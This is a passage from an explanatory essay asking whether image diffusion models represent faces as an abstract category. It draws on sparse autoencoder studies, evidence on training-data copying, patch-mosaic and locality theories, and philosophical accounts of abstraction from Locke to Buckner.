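| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

The last column is LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Random placement would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time. The researchers concluded that layout is already fixed midway through the process, when style can still change, and that late edits affect only small details of texture.

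A style edit counted as successful if it increased resemblance to the style at all, which is a lenient standard. In the early stage, adding the cartoon feature raised CLIP's score in 77% of cases, even though it rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon. The average increase in CLIP's score was about three times larger in the middle stage than in either of the others, which supports the researchers' conclusion better than the success rates do.

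The layout results have a different complication, because the researchers set the edit strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the late stage. The early edits might have worked better partly because they were stronger. But the middle-stage edits were strong enough to have an effect, since they visibly distorted the images without moving the objects. In one case, strengthening the book features in the top left turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book where it was.

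Each step had its own sparse autoencoder, so feature 1,722 at one step has no built-in connection to feature 1,722 at another. To follow a style across steps, the researchers had to match features by how similar their names were.

### How content varies by layer

In *Revelio*, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5's activations for real photographs, using empty prompts. They averaged each unit's activation over the whole photograph, so their features describe whole photographs. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they took the ten photographs that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their category numbers. A low standard deviation should mean that most of the ten came from the same category.

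| Layer, from the bottleneck towards the output | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 (varied objects) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First block after it | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

Breeds were clearest in the second block, while varied objects were clearest at the bottleneck. Breed features were purest at time step 25 out of 1,000, when the photographs had very little added noise, and features for varied objects were purest at step 200.

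The measure is flawed because category numbers are arbitrary. A feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 scores better than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30. The collection has 37 breeds, so the breed numbers of ten photographs picked at random would have a standard deviation of between 10 and 11. Even the best layer's 8.59 is not far below that, so many of its features must mix several breeds. For the 101 categories of varied objects, random choice would give nearly 30 if all were equally common, so the bottleneck's 9.35 is much more impressive. Kim and colleagues' classifier gives better evidence about breeds, which it identified with 88.6% accuracy from the second block and 70.0% from the bottleneck.

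In SDXL Turbo, the prompt influences the image through 11 blocks of layers. Surkov and colleagues chose the four that seemed to affect the image most and trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features for each, using images from 1.5 million prompts.

To test whether a feature had a consistent subject, the researchers took ten images that strongly activated it and used CLIP to measure how similar they were to each other. For comparison, unrelated images scored 0.57 on average and images made from the same prompt scored 0.89. The researchers also turned features down and measured how much the colours changed, on a scale from 0 to 765, inside and outside the area where the feature had been active.

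| Block | Apparent role | Similarity for sparse features | Similarity for units | Colour change inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 | 148 / 116 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 | 69 / 32 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 | 105 / 38 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 | 125 / 27 |

Features were more consistent than units in every block, although only slightly in mid.0, the bottleneck. In the composition block, turning a feature down changed the whole picture almost as much as it changed the area where the feature had been active, while in the style block the effect was mostly local. Composition comes before style in the order of the blocks, which resembles the order Tinaz and colleagues found across time steps, even though SDXL Turbo can do both in one step.

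Surkov and colleagues also tested whether features or units work better for editing images. They generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as a calm woman and a laughing woman. They then moved the most distinctive features from one image's activations to the other's, within the area of the relevant face or object. Across 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit, editing features brought images closer to the new prompt than editing units did, for the same amount of visible change. The exception was deleting objects, which often reappeared elsewhere in the image.

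A much simpler method, copying all the activations in the selected area, was also highly effective. A successful edit therefore shows that the transferred activations carry the relevant content, but it is weaker evidence that the network builds images out of these particular features.

### Features for faces and parts of faces

None of these groups was looking for a face feature, but they found several related ones. Tinaz and colleagues found a feature covering a person's face that resembles a face feature, but they displayed it for only one image, so it's unclear whether it responds to other faces or stays inactive for everything else. Several features were often active in the same region, and the researchers suggested that for a bowl of food, one might stand for "food" and another for "round". The feature covering the face could likewise stand for skin or a rounded shape.

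Surkov and colleagues described more of their features individually. Many came from an image of a sloth dressed as a professor at a barbecue.

- In the bottleneck, one feature was active on the bottom right part of faces and another on the left part of faces, including animals' faces. A third was active on necks and things worn around them.
- In the block for local detail, one feature was active on the lower jaws of animals. The researchers called another an "ear feature" and tried it out on the ears of a pirate and a cat.
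- In the composition block, one feature corresponded to glasses and sunglasses. Another was linked to the words "professor sloth", and turning it down removed or changed the sloth's cartoonish face.
- They also found a "beard feature", which they applied to the chin area and subtracted from a picture of a pirate.

None of these is a feature for the whole face. Two of the bottleneck features correspond to positions within a face rather than named parts such as noses. This is less surprising given how precisely the layers represent position. Linear probes identified locations on the grid with 96% to 99% accuracy from the activations entering each of the four blocks.

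In the transformer-based generator DiT, Kim and colleagues found a feature that responded most strongly to images of orange cats' faces. They found it using a collection of only cat and dog images, so the feature might respond just as strongly to a ginger-haired person or a pumpkin. Their collection of varied objects, Caltech-101, includes human faces, so researchers could use the same method to look for a feature that distinguishes faces from other objects.

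### Features matched to facial attributes

He and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from attributes such as smiling and looking for features that matched them. They used diffusion models trained on portraits without captions, and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for the 512 units at the bottleneck. For each attribute, they learned a weight matrix W_Δ that turned the feature strengths s into a change in the activations:

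Δh = W_Δ s + b_Δ.

Training rewarded changes that made the finished image match a phrase such as "smiling face", as measured by CLIP. The features with the largest weights were the candidates for that attribute.

The candidates were tested with linear classifiers on equal numbers of portraits with and without each attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attribute | Best feature | Best 4 | Best 16 |
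|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 73.6% | 81.8% |
| Young | 65.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 85.1% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

The best single feature for smiling was wrong a third of the time, which makes it a poor smile detector, though He and colleagues stressed that it did far better than chance. Detection improved steadily as more features were used, up to 16, which suggests that information about smiling is spread over many of them.

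Editing gave the opposite result, with the single best feature producing the cleanest changes. Each edit's score was the change in the target attribute divided by the average change in other attributes, as measured by a recognition network. For smiling, the best feature alone scored 4.5, compared with 3.2 for Kwon and colleagues' method. Adding more features lowered the score. Scores also varied substantially with the choice of recognition network.

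These edits are weaker evidence about the feature than they first appear. He and colleagues added the matching column of W_Δ to the activations, rather than the feature's own direction f, and they had trained that column specifically to produce a smile. The feature's strength controlled how much of the column they added, but the column supplied the smile. A direct test would add f and check whether the person smiled.

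### Where the names come from

Researchers must name a feature before they can say what it represents, and the names usually come from other networks. For the composition block, Surkov and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, 14 images for each feature and asked for a short description. Some descriptions were precise ("Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses"), but others were vague ("Concept of containment or organized enclosure"). Tinaz and colleagues avoided language models partly because the descriptions can depend on how the request is worded. They used recognition networks instead, which limited them to the names those networks supplied.

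Surkov and colleagues tested the features' descriptions by generating images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each description and checking whether the feature was active. On average, it was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% of random images. If 1% of all images fitted the description, about 9% of the images that activated a feature with these average rates would fit it. The rates varied widely between features, and some of the misses could have occurred because the description was bad or the image didn't follow its prompt.

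They also turned on each feature by itself while the model ran with an empty prompt. The CLIP score for how well the resulting images matched the feature's description was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for images that strongly activated the feature and 0.12 for random images. GPT-4o had never seen the images made with an empty prompt, so this is good evidence that the descriptions often capture both when a feature is active and what it does. However, the scores come from CLIP, so the test still relies on how another network represents the category.

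Turning a feature up or down can also help to name it in the first place. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tried this on two recognition networks, using a decoder that redraws an image from a network's activations. If a feature has strength s and direction f, they changed the activations to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)sf,

so that γ = 1 left the image alone and other values weakened or strengthened the feature. For one feature, the top images showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the birds were also in flight or had prominent tails. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that it stood for the colour.

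To measure the benefit of the redrawn images, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. Given examples of images that activated the feature strongly and weakly, it was right 73.0% of the time for one set of bird photographs. Adding the redrawn images raised this to 74.8%. Accuracy rose in seven of eight comparisons, but by less than two percentage points each time. The interventions changed the feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, as measured by feeding the redrawn images back into the network.

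These features came from recognition networks, which don't produce images, so a separate decoder was needed. An image generator can show the effect of a feature directly, so the method should be easier to apply there. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used 32,000 features to find things that four generators draw too rarely, such as bird feeders, or too often, such as palm trees. But those features also came from a recognition network, DINOv2, which was applied to the finished pictures, so the results reveal little about how the generators represent those things.

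### Whether the features belong to the network

A sparse autoencoder could also produce features that reflect its own training more than the network it describes. One way to check is to train it twice from different random starting points. Surkov and colleagues mention early work on language models in which separate training runs found largely the same features. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, later found that only about 30% of the features matched between runs for a large sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model. If "face" appeared as one feature in one run and as a group of narrower features in the next, we could not safely assume that the network itself represents faces in either way.

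In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights. An automatic procedure that names features and tests the names gave these features scores similar to those from trained models. A sparse autoencoder, like a probe, can pick up structure that random layers pass on from their input. The face-selective units in untrained recognition networks may have a similar explanation.

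This objection applies especially to text-to-image models, because the prompt enters the denoiser at many layers. A denoiser with random weights would still receive the text encoder's output for "dog", and a sparse autoencoder might find a "dog" feature there even though the denoiser had learned nothing about dogs. Interventions answer part of the objection. Tinaz and colleagues moved objects successfully in 80% of their early attempts, whereas a denoiser with random weights couldn't use a dog feature to draw a dog in a chosen corner. But much of the evidence for individual face features shows only where they are active.

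Of these objections, researchers have measured reconstruction error most thoroughly in image generators, and Surkov and colleagues tested the names they gave features in several ways. They also showed that features learned from SDXL Turbo's single step still accounted for most of the variation in activations over the 20 steps of the original SDXL, so the features don't depend on one narrow set of training data. But neither they nor Tinaz and colleagues reported how well features matched across repeated training runs, or what a sparse autoencoder would find in an untrained denoiser. Both checks would take little computing time, since Tinaz and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a single graphics processor in about an hour for one of the larger layers and about 20 minutes for the bottleneck.

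## Whether a face could be drawn without a category of face

Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders all depend on access to a network's activations. A simpler argument needs only the pictures that the network makes.

1. The generator draws new, coherent faces.
2. A network can't draw new, coherent faces unless it represents the category "face".
3. Therefore, the generator represents the category "face".

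The conclusion follows from the premises, and most people who have used a good generator would accept that it draws new faces. The weak point is the claim that a network could not draw them without representing the category of face. "Represents" also has to mean more than that the information is present in the network.

A network could produce a convincing face without a category of face in at least two ways. It could store photographs and reproduce them, in which case the faces wouldn't be new, or it could assemble faces from small pieces of many photographs.

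### Why perfect training would produce copies

Training a diffusion model penalises the squared difference between the denoiser's estimate and the clean image. For a finite set of training images x₁, x₂ and so on, there is an exact formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible error. Given a noisy image y, its estimate is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

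Here ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of y and xᵢ, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights add up to 1, and the weight on each training image xᵢ is the probability that y is a noisy version of it.

Suppose two training photographs are at squared distances of 4 and 6 from the noisy image. When σ² is 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the estimate is a blend. When σ² is 0.1, the same distances give weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the estimate is almost exactly the nearer photograph. Each denoising step also moves the image towards the nearer photograph, which increases that photograph's weight at the next step. The process therefore always ends at a training image.

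Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, concluded that a diffusion model can produce original images only if it falls short of the optimum it is trained towards. A perfect denoiser would draw flawless faces using only its training photographs and a measure of distance. A coherent face is therefore no evidence of a category unless we know that it isn't a copy.

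### How often trained models copy

Real models sometimes copy their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the result as a suspected copy and compared it with the training images. They found 94 copies by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 in total after also checking by eye. Most of these (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person.

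That is about one caption in 3,200, even though the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Imagen, a Google model with more weights and a smaller training set, had a much higher rate, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 images they tried. They also trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection, among about a million images from these models.

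These figures make copying an unlikely explanation for most generated faces, but the definition of a copy was deliberately narrow. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable portrait that did not count as a copy because it was not close to any single training image. A face blended from several stored photographs could be excluded for the same reason.

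### Two networks that draw the same new face

An experiment on faces gives stronger evidence against copying. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained a U-Net denoiser on each of two sets of photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces. The sets had no photographs in common, and the researchers had removed duplicates. They then gave both networks the same starting noise. They repeated the experiment with sets ranging from one photograph to 100,000.

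With up to 100 photographs in each training set, both networks reproduced photographs from their own sets, so their outputs differed. With 1,000, each network's output resembled one of its training photographs but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks drew nearly identical faces that did not resemble the photographs in either set.

The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which compares two images pixel by pixel and equals 1 when they match except in overall scale. As the training sets grew, the two networks' images became more similar to each other and less similar to their closest training photographs. Networks trained on small sets also denoised their own training photographs much better than new ones. At 100,000 photographs, this difference had disappeared at every noise level.

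Neither network can have copied the face they both drew, since they had no training photographs in common. The face must have come from what the two sets of photographs shared, along with the design of the network. This is good evidence that a diffusion model can draw new faces, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the true range of human faces, because two networks with the same design could make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues defined generalisation as independence from the particular training images, and noted that networks could meet this definition and still share such errors.

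The networks could also agree without either having a category. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, repeated the experiment with two sets of 30,000 portraits, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and with both U-Nets and transformers. They also calculated what a linear denoiser would draw. Such a denoiser uses only the average value of each pixel and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. It breaks an image's difference from the average portrait into a set of fixed patterns, and multiplies the amount of each pattern by

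λ / (λ + σ²),

where λ is how much that pattern varies across the training portraits. When σ² is 1, a pattern with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its strength, while one with a variance of 0.25 keeps 20%.

The linear denoisers for the two sets drew almost the same images, which also resembled those from the trained networks. When Wang and colleagues divided the portraits so that the two sets had different averages or variances, the trained networks' images matched much less closely. Much of the convergence may therefore reflect simple pixel statistics that any two large sets of portraits share. These statistics include an average portrait, which is a blurred face, but a single fixed template is much less than a category whose members can look different.

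Pixel statistics explain only part of the convergence. Images closer to the linear prediction were more consistent between the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.24. Networks can also learn patterns that a linear denoiser can't, such as ones that depend on the image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks separated image from noise using wave-like patterns that followed the contours in each picture. The networks did this even with artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, so the tendency isn't specific to faces. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of such patterns in convolutional denoisers but apparently not in transformers.

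### Assembling a picture from patches

Kamb and Ganguli proposed a detailed account of how a network could draw new images without storing whole photographs or representing whole objects. A convolutional layer computes each output value from only a small area of the input, and it uses the same weights at every position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that has these two limitations.

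1. The unrestricted denoiser compares the whole noisy image with whole photographs, and so ends up copying one of them.
2. If the estimate for each pixel can depend only on a small square patch around it, the denoiser compares that patch with the matching patch in every photograph. Distant parts of the picture can then move towards different photographs.
3. If the same rule applies everywhere, the denoiser doesn't have the pixel's position to go on. It therefore compares the patch with patches from every position in every photograph.

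The estimate for a pixel becomes

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖q − pᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where q is the noisy patch around the pixel, each pᵢ is a training patch and cᵢ is the pixel at its centre. This is the copying formula applied to patches. Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the process settles down, every pixel in the finished image equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

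Their simplest example uses 3 × 3 pixel patches and two training images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted denoiser can draw only those two images, while the patch denoiser can draw any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it. For example, it can draw vertical black and white bands if each band is at least two pixels wide, although neither training image contains an edge.

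Patches make new combinations possible because there are far fewer of them than whole images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models in which each pixel takes one of K fixed values. A patch w pixels wide then has K^(w²) possible versions. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels but only 512 possible 3 × 3 patches, so a modest training set could contain every patch but almost none of the images.

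### How well the patch theory predicts real networks

Kamb and Ganguli gave trained networks and their own formulas the same starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The formulas involve no training, but they need a patch size for each time step, and the researchers chose the sizes that best matched the trained networks. These sizes shrank from much of the image at the start to 3 × 3 pixels at the end. The table gives the median r² over 100 images, where 1 would be perfect agreement. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains clothing.

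| Training images | Network | Patches from any position | Patches from the same position | Copying whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CelebA faces | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
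| CelebA faces | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The "any position" version accounts for the edges of the image, because a patch that overlaps the border contains some information about its position.

At each step, the ResNet's estimate for a pixel could depend on an area of at most 17 × 17 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. Its faces were poorly structured, and patches from any position predicted them best. The U-Net could use the whole image, including its borders, to locate each pixel. Its faces were better structured, and patches from the same position predicted them best.

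Position can therefore explain some of what we might have attributed to a category of face. CelebA's faces have similar positions in the frame, so a denoiser with no component for faces can put eyes in the right place by filling in the eye area from the same area of other photographs. This method depends on the photographs being aligned, and would fail for a face at the edge of a crowd scene.

### Three-legged trousers

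The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The patch formulas often made the same mistakes when given the same noise. In the last part of denoising, the best patch size was less than about five pixels, so two areas further apart than that could each turn into a leg independently.

These networks received a label for the type of clothing to draw, but the label "trousers" didn't ensure two legs, because the final steps didn't coordinate the legs with each other. A network could presumably represent the category "face" and still draw three eyes for the same reason, so the wrong number of parts doesn't prove that the category is missing.

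Most newer generators use attention, which lets the calculation at one place in the image use information from any other place. Kamb and Ganguli tested one such network, a U-Net that someone else had trained on CIFAR-10. Its agreement with the patch theory was 0.77, compared with 0.90 for their own U-Net without attention. They reused the patch sizes from their ResNet, so the theory might have predicted the network's output more accurately with better-chosen sizes.

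In the largest group of images, the network with attention seemed to have formed a recognisable object from the patch mosaic, often by smoothing the background and separating the object from it. Other images were as incoherent as the mosaic, and some showed coherent objects that looked little like the theory's prediction.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a philosophical essay that draws on Martin Heidegger, infers from this work that diffusion models achieve "local plausibility without global understanding". It also argues that attention doesn't replace the patch mechanism. The first claim is reasonable for small convolutional networks that draw three-legged trousers. But networks with attention produced coherent images that the patch theory failed to predict, which counts against extending the claim to them. Kamb and Ganguli left the role of attention as an open question.

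### Where the reliance on nearby pixels comes from

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, found evidence that local denoising depends more on the training images than on the design of convolutional layers, so the theory may also be relevant to transformers. They measured how strongly each pixel of the noisy input affected a given pixel of the denoiser's output. A U-Net and a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had similar patterns of influence, even though a transformer's attention can reach the whole image. In both, the area of influence shrank towards the output pixel as the noise decreased. A linear denoiser had much the same patterns.

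They also added a faint W, in a random colour, to every training image. The pixels in the W then varied together, and a U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped pattern of influence. The network had learned to use distant pixels because they were informative.

In a U-Net trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of centred portraits, the patterns of influence followed the layout of the face, reflecting correlations between distant pixels such as those in the two eyes. Pixel correlations could therefore help make the eyes match, which is a serious problem for the argument from success because matching eyes look like good evidence that a network treats a face as a whole.

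Lukoianov and colleagues then combined the copying formula with influence patterns calculated from the training images, and compared several formulas, including this one, with a trained U-Net. Another formula, from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, also combines local denoisers but doesn't require square patches. The scores are r² averaged over 128 images, and can be negative when a prediction is worse than a constant value.

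| Method | CelebA-HQ faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying whole images | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's square patches | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Patches of other shapes | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Influence patterns from the training images | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| A second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The scores for Kamb and Ganguli's method are lower than the ones they reported, but the two sets aren't comparable because the networks, image sizes and ways of calculating r² differed. In this table, the linear denoiser explained the faces slightly better than square patches did. Even the best formula scored well below the second U-Net, which shows that there was more to predict.

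A formula can score a high r² on portraits while missing the features that make them faces. The square patches erased people's eyes and blurred their features, yet scored 0.80, because most of a portrait's pixels belong to skin, hair and background. High agreement with a patch theory is therefore weak evidence that the network has no representation of faces, since any effect of that representation might be concentrated in a few pixels.

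### When nearby pixels are not enough

Two papers from 2026 examined when local denoising fails in larger models. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that local denoising fails during a short period of the process, around when the kind of content in the image is settled. Before and after this period, a small neighbourhood is enough to denoise a patch. Once it is clear that a picture will show a dog, for example, the denoiser may be able to draw the nose from the head alone. The experiments used DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3, which both use attention.

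Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, offered an explanation. Let A be a patch, B the area around it and C the rest of the image. The quantity

I(A; C | B) = I(A; B and C) − I(A; B)

is the information that the rest of the image provides about the patch once its surroundings are known. If it is zero, a local denoiser can do as well as one that uses the whole image. Distant parts of a picture often depend on each other because they have a common cause. Stripes in one corner predict stripes in another because both belong to a zebra, and someone who already knew it was a zebra would learn less from the distant stripes.

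Liu and colleagues assumed that the label S, such as "zebra", always accounts for at least a fixed fraction α of this long-range dependence. It follows that

α · I(A; C | B) ≤ I(S; A, B and C).

When there is so much noise that even the whole image reveals nothing about the label, the right-hand side is zero, so distant context can't help. It also stops helping once a patch's immediate surroundings are enough to identify the label. Distant context can help only at noise levels in between, when the whole image gives some indication of the label but the patch's surroundings aren't enough to identify it.

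This proof is the best theoretical reason here to think that categories help make images coherent. But it concerns the relationship between images and their labels, not the components of a network. A network could gather the information it needs from distant parts of an image without having any one component for "zebra".

The researchers tested their assumption on Stable Diffusion 3 by preventing distant parts of the image from influencing each other and measuring how much the denoiser's estimate changed. A five-word description of the scene reduced this change by 21%, and one of 35 to 39 words reduced it by 24%, leaving more than three-quarters of the effect. The descriptions came from outside the denoiser, so the test doesn't show that the denoiser would supply the category itself.

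The number of parts is an exception to the assumption. Liu and colleagues point out that a label can make distant regions depend on each other more, and give the total number of objects as an example. If a face must have exactly two eyes, drawing one on the left affects how many should appear elsewhere. The category sets the number, but the network still has to keep track of what it has drawn. This may be why the networks given the label "trousers" could draw three legs.

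### What is left for a category to explain

Consistent lighting across a generated face is poor evidence that the network represents faces as a category. Both cheeks tend to be bright or dark in the same photograph, and a linear denoiser can use that kind of correlation. It isn't specific to faces either, since the same lamp also lights the wall behind. None of these studies measured lighting directly, but there is no obvious reason why consistent lighting would require a representation of faces.

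Correctly arranged features and matching eyes are better evidence, but only when faces can appear anywhere in the image. In aligned portraits, fixed positions and correlations between pixels could account for much of both. In varied scenes, two pixels that fall on the eyes in one picture might fall on a wall and a sleeve in the next, so correlating those positions would help little. The network would have to relate one eye to the other wherever the face was, at any size or angle.

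The correct number of parts is the hardest of these to explain by patches, because a small patch contains no information about the total. But attention could get the number right without a category of face. Two eyes could make a third nearby less likely through connections between eyes alone, and similar connections could link eyes to noses and noses to mouths.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a generator on scenes with faces of many sizes, positions and angles, and counting how often the generated faces had two matching eyes. They could then look for a component that responds to whole faces and weaken it. If that component coordinates the parts, the generator should still draw eyes and mouths, but in the wrong numbers or places, or in colours that don't match. If the faces only became fainter or less common, as people did when Bau and colleagues turned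 off units in the conference-room generator, something else would be coordinating the parts.

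## What would make a representation abstract

A component that coordinated the eyes and mouths of faces might work only for frontal photographs. It would then represent one common kind of face, and few people would call it an abstraction. Philosophers disagreed about what a general idea could be long before neural networks existed, and the same network can still have abstract representations under one modern definition but not under another.

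### Locke's triangle

John Locke asked in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) how people get from particular triangles to the general idea of a triangle. Every triangle they see has definite angles and proportions, but the general idea has to cover all triangles. Locke concluded that it must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once".

George Berkeley ridiculed this passage in 1710. He thought of ideas as images, and an image has to have specific details. Anyone who pictures a triangle, for example, pictures one with particular angles. In his view, people reason about triangles in general by considering one triangle and attending only to what it shares with other triangles.

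David Hume agreed, and explained in 1739 how a particular image could stand for a class. The word "triangle" brings one triangle to mind, along with a readiness to think of others. Someone who pictures an equilateral triangle and then claims that every triangle has three equal angles will soon think of triangles that don't. Hume could not explain how the mind finds the right examples, and attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

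An image generator illustrates Berkeley's point, because every face it draws is a particular face, with a particular apparent age. Even the blurred face that a denoiser estimates at an early step is a particular picture, with a definite colour at every pixel. A general representation of faces would have to be somewhere other than the image. It could be in a hidden layer, whose activations don't have to look like anything. Or the network might have no such representation, only the ability to draw one particular face after another, which is closer to Hume's account.

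### Invariance

A unit or direction is invariant under a change T if its activation u is the same before and after the change:

u(T(x)) = u(x).

A unit that represents faces abstractly should respond similarly when the head turns, the lighting changes or a pencil drawing replaces a photograph. It also has to respond less to things other than faces, because a unit with the same activation for every image is perfectly invariant but represents nothing.

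Exact invariance is too strict a requirement for most categories. Some mathematical properties meet it, such as the number of objects in a set, which is the same in whatever order someone counts them. But Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, follows Wittgenstein in holding that the members of an everyday category such as "chair" share no single feature. A unit with activations of 0.9 for frontal faces, 0.7 for profiles, 0.6 for drawn faces and at most 0.3 for everything else isn't invariant, but it tolerates these changes well enough to separate faces from other things.

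Invariance also suits recognition better than generation. A recognition network can discard the angle of a head and still classify the image as a face, but a generator has to draw the head at some angle, so only part of its representation can be invariant. In Progressive GAN, for example, all the information that determines the image passes through each layer. If every unit in one layer were invariant to pose, the network could not draw the same face in two poses.

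### Transformational abstraction

Buckner proposes replacing invariance with tolerance, which comes in degrees. Variation in position, size and viewing angle makes almost any category hard to recognise, and computer-vision researchers call these nuisance variables. In terms of pixels, a cat seen from the front may be more like a dog seen from the front than like the same cat seen from behind. Transformational abstraction converts images, step by step, into a form in which the two views of the cat are closer to each other than to the dog. Buckner defines one form of representation as more abstract than another, for a given set of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the variation that makes those tasks difficult.

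Buckner explains how layers achieve this in convolutional recognition networks, which alternate between filtering and pooling. Each filter detects a feature, such as a vertical edge, at every position. Pooling then passes on only the strongest activation in each small neighbourhood. Suppose an edge detector has activations of 0, 0.9, 0 and 0 at four neighbouring positions. If the edge moves one place to the right, they become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0. The maximum is 0.9 in both cases, so the next layer receives the same number. That layer can combine edges into corners, and further pooling makes the corners tolerant of small shifts too. After many repetitions, a flat boundary can separate images of one category from those of others, which a linear probe also requires.

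On this account, Locke's general triangle is a region in the space of a layer's activations. Equilateral and scalene triangles are different points in the region, and the region itself has no angles. Buckner suggests that running the process backwards, from a point in the region to a particular example, would answer Hume's question. One network demonstrated this by drawing chairs from many viewpoints and producing new designs part-way between two existing ones. Pooling discards some detail, which such a network has to learn to fill in. But recognition networks lose less than one might expect. Buckner cites a 2016 finding that information about nuisance variables was easiest to recover from their deepest layers.

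Adversarial examples are a difficulty for this account. A little carefully chosen noise, almost invisible to people, can make a recognition network confidently put an image in the wrong category. Buckner replies that such images don't occur naturally and needn't matter to a broad explanation of how mammals categorise what they see. That is reasonable for Buckner's purpose, but less so for working out what a particular component represents. If such noise turns off a "face" unit, the unit may be responding to a texture that faces usually have.

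Edmund Husserl raised a more general objection to empiricist theories of abstraction. A face resembles other faces in some respects and a dinner plate in others. Extracting the category from examples requires comparing them in the right respect, but choosing that respect seems to require already having the category. In a recognition network, the labels determine which respect is relevant. An unconditional generator has no labels, and nothing in its training leads it to treat pose or style as a nuisance, because it has to draw them too. Buckner's definition therefore applies to such a generator only after someone has chosen the classification tasks. This may be why Kadkhodaie and colleagues' denoiser grouped dogs by pose rather than breed.

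The mechanism doesn't transfer easily to image generators either. A GAN's generator turns a small grid into a larger one, so it doesn't need pooling, and transformer denoisers such as DiT don't pool neighbouring activations between layers. These networks could still meet Buckner's definition, but only through a different mechanism.

### Information that matters at a distance

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, describes abstractions as the information about a thing that stays relevant far away from it (AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*). A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but little besides the gear's speed matters to the rest of the machine. Similarly, six numbers are enough to give the position and orientation of a water bottle.

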